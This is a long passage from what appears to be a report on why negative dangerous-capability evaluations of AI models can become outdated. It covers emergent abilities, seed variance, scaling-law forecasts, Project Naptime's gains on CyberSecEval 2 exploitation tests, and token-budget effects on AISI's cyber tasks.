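Recovering from errors can make a large difference. If a model with *p* = 0.90 notices each failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 0.99, and its chance of completing 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. A scaffold that reports errors back to the model could produce part of this gain without further training.

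A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of those that answered without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Per-step accuracy measured on an older model without reasoning would therefore be a poor guide to how a reasoning successor would do on long tasks.

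Evidence on longer practical tasks is mixed. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a continuous version of the same formula, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would then complete four-hour tasks about 6% of the time. Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates instead decline as a task goes on, as quoted in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). On one of the curves fitted to recent models, the same agent would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks. According to the paper, however, comparing different tasks cannot show whether the failure rate falls within each task or the tasks differ in difficulty. Evaluators would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out. Until they do, a developer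 who uses the constant-rate formula may underestimate what a model can do on long tasks.

Average step scores are least reliable as a warning when some steps are much harder than others. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step task and succeeds 99% of the time at 31 of the steps but 2% of the time at the remaining one. Its average success rate per step is 96%, from which the formula would predict a 27% chance of finishing. The true figure is 1.5%. If further training then raises the hard step to 99%, the chance of finishing jumps to 72%, while the average step score rises by only three points. A human attacker who could do the hard step would get the same benefit immediately. To see this, an evaluator would need separate scores for each step, and would also need to know whether skill at the hard step was likely to develop gradually.

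### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Researchers still disagree about how many of the jumps the choice of metric explains. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) holds that apparent emergence largely disappears under smooth metrics. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues survey a large body of research on the inner workings of models and conclude that metrics account for some of the reported cases but not all.

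*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), is one of the studies that support the survey's view. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pre-training loss rather than by size or computation. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size.

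On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were two collections of exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in each language. On these, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with two smooth metrics. The probability that a model gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options equal probability. This early improvement came from the models learning to guess more evenly, so it was not evidence that they knew the answers.

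This is good evidence against the strongest version of the metric objection, at least for exam questions. Du and colleagues did not report smooth scores for the mathematics problems, so the strict metric could still be responsible there. It is also unclear what the models learned at the threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, attributes the jump on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. If so, the models may have had some of the knowledge before their scores rose, and better elicitation might have brought it out.

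A developer could not have used the threshold to predict the jump, because the threshold was visible only once some model had passed it. Du and colleagues caution that loss values from models trained on different text are not directly comparable, so the 2.2 figure does not apply to other companies' models. They also say that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

### Sudden changes during training

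The BIG-Bench dispute was mostly about separate models of different sizes. Changes within one training run are more relevant to a developer deciding whether to reuse a result from an earlier checkpoint.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) documented in detail an ability that appeared suddenly during training. Modern language models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when it predicts the next one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. After reading "A B C A B", a model with induction heads will tend to predict "C". To measure how well models use what they have already read, Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models over the course of training and compared how well each predicted the 500th token of a passage with how well it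 predicted the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability arrived in a short window early in training, at the same time as the induction heads, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Barez and colleagues put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text.

The metric here is smooth, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the change. Olsson and colleagues also altered the design of some models so that induction heads could form more easily, and the improvement shifted to match, which suggests that the heads cause it. They regard their evidence as strong for small models and weaker for large ones. They were concerned that dangerous behaviour could also emerge abruptly.

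*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes a stranger example, the phenomenon it is named after, in small networks trained on simple mathematical tasks. A network could learn its training examples perfectly while still performing at chance on new ones, then begin to get the new ones right much later. Anyone who stopped testing before then would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples and would never do more.

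It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models, which usually see much more data and repeat it much less. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking apply to large-scale pre-training. Induction heads are a closer parallel, but they form very early in training, long before a company would test for dangerous abilities. Both examples show that nearby checkpoints can differ in ability even when their overall loss is similar, but not that a skill such as exploiting an industrial control system would appear in the same way late in training.

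### The same recipe with a different random seed

Some of what looks like sudden emergence may be chance. A model starts training with random weights, and its training data is usually shuffled. Both depend on a starting number called the seed. Developers of large models can rarely afford to repeat a full training run with another seed, so a graph of ability against scale usually has one model at each point.

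Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds to see what such graphs leave out. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split by seed into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with only one model at each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with a smooth measure of error.

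To test larger models with less computing, the researchers used the 500-million-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. They reset its last layers to random values and trained it further, repeating this 80 times for each mixture of data. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, some of the models scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from random guessing. When the share was above 20%, all 80 models scored around that level or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did so consistently at 10%.

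In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the timing of a new ability varies as well. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints from throughout training, using ten random seeds for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. On a task of continuing a repeated pattern, the ability appeared at widely different points in training, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded. The probability a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually a gap of 1,000 training steps.

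These results make a safety margin harder to calculate. Suppose that 30% of training runs with a given recipe would produce a model with some dangerous skill. A developer's first model has a 70% chance of lacking the skill, in which case an accurate test will come back negative. If the developer then trains a successor from scratch with the same recipe, the successor has a 30% chance of having the skill. The expected improvement from the recipe is zero, but the real change, *g* in the inequality *s* + *e* + *g* < *T*, could be large. A checkpoint that continues from the tested model's weights is safer in this respect because it inherits that model's abilities and gaps, although the Pythia results suggest that a missing skill may appear later.

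The 30% example may not apply exactly to frontier models, because the experiments used small models and narrow tasks, and in the Qwen case the researchers rebuilt only the last layers. In both studies, larger models succeeded more consistently. Barez and colleagues also cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across runs, although some runs differ substantially. Chance probably matters most for skills that a model is just becoming able to learn, and for a developer with a small safety margin, the dangerous skill may be one of these.

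### Looking for warnings inside the model

Even if no score reveals an ability before it appears, there might be signs of it in the model's internal workings. In the Pythia experiments, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task and copied them into the checkpoint just before it. Changing up to 16 attention heads this way recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, so the earlier one had mainly failed to attend to the right parts of the input.

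Grokking, in which a network's test score rises suddenly after a long plateau, is a more hopeful example. Researchers took apart networks that had learned modular arithmetic (the kind used for clocks, where 9 + 5 gives 2) and found that the part doing the correct calculation had grown gradually during the plateau. Measuring that growth would have shown progress while the test score stayed at chance. Sharp changes in larger models may develop in a similar way. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly learned to act like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sudden improvement.

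For now, though, a developer could not base a safety case on such measures. Nearly all the evidence for them is retrospective, according to Barez and colleagues. Researchers wait until the model has the ability, work out which internal structure produces it, and then look back through saved checkpoints for the structure's beginnings. Someone trying to predict whether the next checkpoint will have a new ability does not yet have the finished structure to look for. Researchers have had some success predicting abilities, including by fine-tuning smaller models so that an ability shows up early, but Barez and colleagues consider forecasting underdeveloped for the broader abilities that matter to safety.

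## Forecasting a model's scores before it is trained: GPT-4 and after

Developers can often predict a large model's loss quite accurately before they train it. If they could predict its abilities equally well, they could forecast a successor's score on a dangerous task and check that it stayed below the capability threshold, rather than assume that an old negative result still applied. The forecast would give them *g*, the gain from later training, in the inequality *s* + *e* + *g* < *T*.

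### From computation to loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. OpenAI used this form for GPT-4:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *C* is the training computation and *b* is a negative number. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, because no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose *c* is 1.7, *b* is −0.15 and the latest model has a loss of 2.2, which is 0.5 above the minimum. Ten times as much computation multiplies that 0.5 by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, which lowers the loss to about 2.05. Another factor of ten lowers it to 1.95. The gains shrink, but they follow a regular curve, so a developer can fit the curve to small training runs and extend it to a large one.

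A developer cannot forecast a model's abilities from its predicted loss alone. Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most tokens have nothing to do with hacking or biology, so a model could become much better at finding software flaws while its average loss barely changed. The developer also needs to know how loss relates to the score on a particular task, and can measure that relationship only on models that already exist.

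### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of both kinds. To predict the loss, OpenAI fitted the formula above to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but with no more than 1/10,000 of its computation. It made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without using any partial results from that run. GPT-4's final loss, measured on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data, was very close to the prediction.

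The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems that ask a model to write short functions in Python. The largest models behind this forecast had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI did not extrapolate the pass rate itself. It took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged these, and found that the result roughly followed a power law:

−average(log pass rate) = *αC*^(−*k*)

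Suppose *k* is 0.1 and the left-hand side is 2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of *e*⁻², or 14%. Using a thousand times as much computation would halve the left-hand side to 1, for a typical pass rate of 37%. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible long before a model is useful for programming.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

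The method doesn't work for problems that the small models never solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. That is reasonable for a coding benchmark, but it excludes abilities that today's model doesn't show at all, which are the ones that matter most in an inability argument. Running more attempts would be impractical if the small model's true success rate were one in a billion.

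OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that changed direction. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of these tasks, "hindsight neglect", the model reads about a bet and judges whether the person was right to make it. The correct answer depends on the odds at the time, but the model is also told the outcome, which is misleading because a foolish bet wins or a sensible one loses. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4. If the task had measured a dangerous skill, that forecast would have made the model seem safer than it was.

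The published forecasts covered a small part of what GPT-4 could do. They did not include, for example, the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in the top 10%. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

### Predicting accuracy in two steps

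Meta predicted benchmark scores for Llama 3, its 2024 family of open models, in two steps. It first trained a series of small models and fitted the relation between training computation and loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, a measure closer to the tested ability than loss on general text. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. The small models would have covered only the bottom of the curve, so Meta added models from its older Llama 2 family, which had used much more computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the method extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of computation and slightly underestimated the accuracy of the largest Llama 3 model.

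The second step was possible because Llama 2 could already answer many of the questions. For an ability that no existing model has, a developer could fit only the flat part of the curve, and many different curves start with the same flat part.

People outside the companies can also make two-step forecasts, though they have to guess more of the inputs. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, a forum post, reviews one such forecast. It used estimated training inputs to predict loss, then used loss to predict the score on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, assuming a straight-line relation between the two. The predicted loss was 1.87. Working backwards from GPT-4's actual MMLU score of 86.4% gives a loss of about 1.85. The agreement is encouraging but partly circular, because the 1.85 comes from the same assumed line and not from OpenAI. The forecast also assumed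 that GPT-4 would contain no major algorithmic advance.

Small errors in the first step can become large ones in the second. Suppose that accuracy on a task follows an S-curve that reaches 50% at a loss of 1.95:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + *e*^((*L* − 1.95)/0.05))

The formula gives an accuracy of 12% for a forecast loss of 2.05. If the finished model's loss is 2.00, its accuracy is 27%. With a capability threshold of 20%, an error of about 2% in the loss is enough for the forecast to place the model below the threshold when the finished model is above it.

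### How large the errors are

The average score over many tasks is much easier to forecast than the score on any one of them. Owen (2024) predicted the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones, across one order of magnitude of computation. The forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and by 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) describes the underlying data, which covered 11 model architectures, 36 model sizes and five orders of magnitude of computation. Overall performance followed a fairly smooth S-curve.

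Averaging helps because a forecast that is too high on one task offsets one that is too low on another. If the errors on BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks were independent, averaging would cut an 18-point error to about 18/√23, or 4 points. The observed error was 6 points, which suggests that the errors are partly shared across tasks, as they would be if a whole generation of models improved faster than expected. Adding more tasks would not cancel the shared part.

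An 18-point error is too large for most safety arguments. If a developer forecasts that a successor will complete a hacking task 5% of the time, and the threshold is 20%, a typical error in the wrong direction would put the model above the threshold. But Owen found that single-task forecasts were significantly better than chance, so they may still help a developer decide which tests to run first.

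Scores on many tasks don't follow a simple scaling law. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance relates to pre-training loss. After a suitable transformation of the scores, the relation was close to a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

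Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Schaeffer, whose work on metrics started the dispute over sudden abilities, examined this problem with other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20 and its nearest rival 0.15, with the rest spread over other words. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.30 but the rival 0.35, perhaps because it has learned a common misconception. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer, which is the usual measure of improvement, but it gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. The researchers found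 that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options vary together as computation increases, and suggested that scaling laws for incorrect options might be achievable.

Agent tasks add another source of error, because the score also depends on the scaffold. In early 2025, a group of forecasters backtested six methods, applying each to older data and checking its predictions against later scores that were already known. One of the best predicted a model's Elo rating (a score based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers) from its release date, then predicted the benchmark score from that rating, without using any computation figures. For the start of 2026, the group forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and agents with little elicitation 54%.

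*The November Revolution*, an online book chapter, puts the best score in late November 2025 at nearly 80%. The forecasters had warned that their figures might be too low because they had not allowed for growth in run-time computation, but their higher forecast was about seven points too high. Overestimating a score is harmless in a safety case. The 33-point gap between their two forecasts is more troubling, since it comes entirely from different assumptions about how much effort goes into the agent around the model.

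### Making an ability appear early

Forecasts based on existing scores fail when every existing model scores at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) addresses this by fine-tuning models on the task. A model that fails when given only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning. The ability therefore appears in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in still weaker ones.

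The researchers fine-tune each of a set of small models and checkpoints on different amounts of data from the task. For each amount, they find the pre-training loss at which performance starts to rise above chance. They then fit a curve, which they call an emergence law, relating that loss to the amount of data. Finally, they extend the curve down to a very small amount of data, which stands in for a model that has had no fine-tuning and sees only a few examples. The extended curve predicts the loss at which such a model will acquire the ability.

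They tried this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On all four, the forecast fell well within 0.1 nats of the true point. A nat is the unit of loss when the formula uses natural logarithms. The estimated probabilities peaked near the true point, with a moderate tail toward later emergence. Uncertainty in that direction is better for safety, because if an ability arrives later than expected, the developer has only prepared for it too early.

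The computation needed to lower the loss by 0.1 nats depends on the scaling law. On the illustrative curve from the start of this section, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 4.4 times as much computation. The actual errors were smaller than 0.1 nats, but even a good forecast of this kind may leave a developer with uncertainty equal to a noticeable fraction of the difference between one model generation and the next.

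Judging by the curve that larger models later revealed, three checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model were already past the point of emergence on GSM8K. Someone who had only the small models would have classed these checkpoints as not yet having the ability, because the very start of a rise is hard to distinguish from chance.

A developer could apply the idea to a dangerous ability by fine-tuning its current model on worked examples of, for instance, exploiting one type of software flaw. If performance stayed at chance even with a large amount of data, the ability would probably not appear soon. If a few hundred examples were enough to teach the model the skill, the next model might manage without any. The developer could then estimate the safety margin even if the current model scored zero without fine-tuning.

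The evidence so far comes from tasks with short answers and plenty of training data, on which larger models were already known to succeed. A full attack on a corporate network takes an expert many hours, so a developer might have only dozens of recorded examples when it would want thousands. The forecast also covers only the point at which a model first does better than chance, not how soon it would become good enough to cause harm. It measures progress by pre-training loss, so it can't account for what later stages of training will add.

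### When pre-training stopped being most of the story

This last limitation hardly mattered in 2023. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that, on average, the two versions did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions. The exam skills came mainly from pre-training, so a forecast based on pre-training covered most of them.

That changed with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 the following month. It built the two from the same pre-trained model, so a forecast based on pre-training loss would have been the same for both. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and R1 at 140 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, and the 90% intervals do not overlap. Models without reasoning had been taking about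 a year to gain seven points.

The index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, among them chess puzzles, mathematics and software engineering, with scores for 264 models. To estimate the trend, Epoch AI fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a record when they came out. The line rises by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and by 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024.

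Someone who had trusted the older line would have gone badly wrong:

| Model | Release | Score | Older trend, extended to that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 134 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 138 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 144 |

By June 2026 the error was about 19 points, or nearly three years of progress at the old rate. Developers had changed how they improved their models, while the forecasting method had stayed the same and the individual scores were sound.

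Reasoning models may not have caused the whole change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and said only that the timing roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The method identifies a single date at which the rate changes, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had little way of knowing that the old trend was over, because several new models are needed to distinguish a new slope from a run of good results.

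The trend also reflects how much computation models use at run time, not only how good they are. Five of the 13 record-setting models in the newer line are OpenAI "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, scored three points above GPT-5.5. A forecast for a successor therefore has to assume both how good the model will be and how much computation its developer will allow for each answer.

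The newer trend may now be breaking too. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 and beaten the earlier trend. Extending the trend line from data collected on 1 September gives 168 for the week of the release, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about six points, or five months, ahead of the central forecast and close to the top of the interval.

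One model at the edge of a 90% interval is weak evidence of a new trend, especially because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds new results. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by November Epoch AI listed it at 169. If the recalculation raised Fable 5.2's score by a similar amount, that increase accounts for about half of the apparent lead.

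### Which forecasts could support a safety claim

An aggregate such as the Epoch index is steady enough for a developer to estimate roughly how large a safety margin it needs. Claude Fable 5, the last model in the September fit, scored 162.5. For a record-setting model at the end of December 2026, less than seven months later, the top of the prediction interval was 176.3. A margin would have had to be nearly 14 points, or about a year of progress at the current rate, to be reasonably sure of covering the next record-setting model until then. The interval is based on the trend continuing, so it does not allow for another change like the one in 2024.

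A dangerous capability is much more specific than an index of general ability, and models with similar overall scores can differ in that capability. Lee's breakdown put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering, at 164 against 167, so ranking their coding skills by the overall index would have given the wrong order. High scores on the index also don't guarantee success outside benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. The index made the models look more capable than they were at this work, but it could make a model look less capable than it is at a skill its developer had deliberately trained, such as finding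 software flaws.

Forecasts are more trustworthy when little changes between the tested model and the later one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small training runs can predict about large ones, cites evidence that the link Du and colleagues found between pre-training loss and ability holds across changes in architecture and even tokenizer. This requires the pre-training data to stay the same. A developer part-way through pre-training could make a fairly good case that the next checkpoint will resemble the last one if the loss has moved only slightly and the relevant scores are graded and above zero. The case is much weaker once reinforcement learning begins, or for a successor trained on different data.

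Even an uncertain forecast that a successor will probably cross a threshold is useful, because the developer can prepare safeguards before training ends. But to rely on a forecast that the successor will stay below the threshold, the developer needs it to be right about one particular skill, under good elicitation, after training that may include new methods. None of the forecasts made since GPT-4 has been that accurate for an ability the earlier models lacked entirely, so the developer would still have to test the successor.

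## Getting more from the same weights: Project Naptime and larger run-time budgets

A negative result can also go out of date for the model that was tested, because people learn to use the same weights better. Some of the gain comes from techniques that nobody had when the evaluators ran their test, and counts toward *g* in the inequality *s* + *e* + *g* < *T*. The rest comes from techniques the evaluators could have used but didn't, so it counts toward *e* and means the result was wrong from the start.

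### A benchmark score that rose twentyfold

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) presented a set of security tests that Meta had built for language models, some of which measured whether a model could exploit flaws in software. The model had to supply an input that triggered the flaw. Meta generated most of the flawed programs at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. One group of tests involved buffer overflows, in which an input too long for its allotted memory spills into neighbouring data. A model earned half a point for changing that data at all and a full point for changing it to a required value.

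Most models scored 0 on the buffer overflow tests, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded from all their exploitation tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence "in their present states", though they expected scores to rise as models got better at programming.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, argued that the tests were unrealistically difficult. A model had to read a whole program and reply with the answer alone, without writing out any reasoning or trying anything. Human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it. Google's scaffold, Project Naptime, let a model work in a similar way. It gave the model room to reason, tools for reading and running code, and automatic checking of its answers. It also let the model start again from scratch several times.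 These are the buffer overflow scores that Google measured with Meta's prompt and with Naptime:

| Model | Meta's prompt, one attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

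An improved model can't explain the gain, because when Google reran Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored even lower than Meta had reported. Google's figure of "up to 20x" compares Meta's score of 0.05 with Naptime's 1.00, so it includes the benefit of extra attempts. The gain is fivefold when Meta's prompt and Naptime both get 20 attempts.

In another respect, the ratio understates the change. Every success with Meta's prompt was a half-point solution, and Glazunov and Brand expected further attempts to level off at around 0.50. An evaluator who kept repeating the original test would have become increasingly confident that GPT-4 Turbo could not fully exploit these flaws, even though it could exploit all of them with Naptime.

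The gain was smaller on a second group of tests, in which the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 with Naptime. But better crash detection alone raised its single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32, and some programs had an easy solution Meta had not intended. After Google removed that solution, the best-of-20 scores were 0.32 with the original prompt and better crash detection, and 0.55 with Naptime.

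The benefit also varied greatly between models. Naptime raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's best-of-20 score on buffer overflows only from 0.19 to 0.21, so an evaluator who had tested only that model could have badly underestimated how much scaffolds would help its successor, GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt may partly explain even the weak results. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when the researchers explicitly told it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

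Meta's broader judgement held up better than its scores. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers, because each test program is known to contain a flaw, while much of the real work is finding where to look. But a safety case that relied on the score of 0.05 would have greatly overstated its safety margin.

### Expressing the gain as training computation

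A gain of 0.7 on one benchmark is hard to compare with a gain of ten percentage points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with computation *C* reaches a score of *p*\* with the technique, and an unaided model would need computation *C*′ to reach *p*\*, then

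compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. The fine-tuning added about 0.1% to the computation used in training.

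Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates from published results for a range of techniques:

| Type of technique | Compute-equivalent gain, where estimated | One-time cost, as a share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, such as a web browser | More than 13 to more than 43 | About 0.01% to 3.3% |
| Prompting, such as worked examples | More than 9 to more than 26 | None |
| Agent scaffolds | More than 10 | None |
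| Choosing among many candidate answers | About 6 to more than 26 | About 0.001% to 0.45% |
| Fine-tuning on better data | About 5 to more than 3,900 | About 0.04% to 10% |

Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. For GPT-4, whose training computation cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000, which many more organisations can afford. Some techniques also make each answer much more expensive, in a few cases 100 times or more. The added expense matters less to an attacker who needs only one success than to a company with millions of users.

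Such factors could shrink or eliminate a safety margin. On the illustrative curves used above for forecasting, a model with a loss of 2.2 solves less than 1% of a set of tasks. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would raise that to about 5%, and a gain of 20 would raise it to about 20%, the capability threshold in that example.

Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in any single one of these estimates. They ran no experiments of their own, and many of the figures are lower bounds because the published results included only a few larger models for comparison. The gains also tend to be narrow. The 3,900 figure is for following instructions, and the same fine-tuning brought no gain on many other language benchmarks. This narrowness is not very reassuring for safety, because dangerous capabilities are usually narrow too.

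Adding these gains to a current model's score would be a mistake, because developers now train models to follow instructions and reason step by step before release. A competent test therefore already includes much of what counted as an enhancement in 2023. The study's recommendation of a "safety buffer" below the hazardous level of capability is more useful today than its numbers.

### Longer attempts by the same model

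Giving a model more tokens requires no new technique. Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to keep token limits low. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), many models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer attempts mostly cost more without succeeding more often. But AISI and the security firm Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

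AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, a little over five points per doubling, the model would pass a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens. Even with a limit of 50 million, the average attempt cost only about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

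The earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was still completing more steps on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model had completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

A test stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded ten failures for Mythos Preview instead of three successes in ten attempts, and evaluators would have concluded that no existing model could carry out the attack from start to finish. This limit would not have been unusual, since AISI had used it for most of its attempts with several older models. Even the upper limit on the success rate after ten failures, 26%, would have been below the 30% that the same weights achieved with 100 million tokens. The average step count was still rising, which would have given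 some warning.

Low token limits particularly affect long tasks. AISI found that the tokens needed to solve a task rise almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a task ten times as long takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Evaluators often summarise such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For the best models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May, takes 12 hours.

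The token limit also affects forecasts. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A developer who extrapolated from tests with low token limits would underestimate both the current model's capabilities and the rate of improvement.

How much extra tokens help depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports tests of six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, going from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, all six models' scores had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. The results probably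 differ because extra tokens help most when a model can check and correct its work. Models can usually do this in hacking tasks, since an attack either works or fails.

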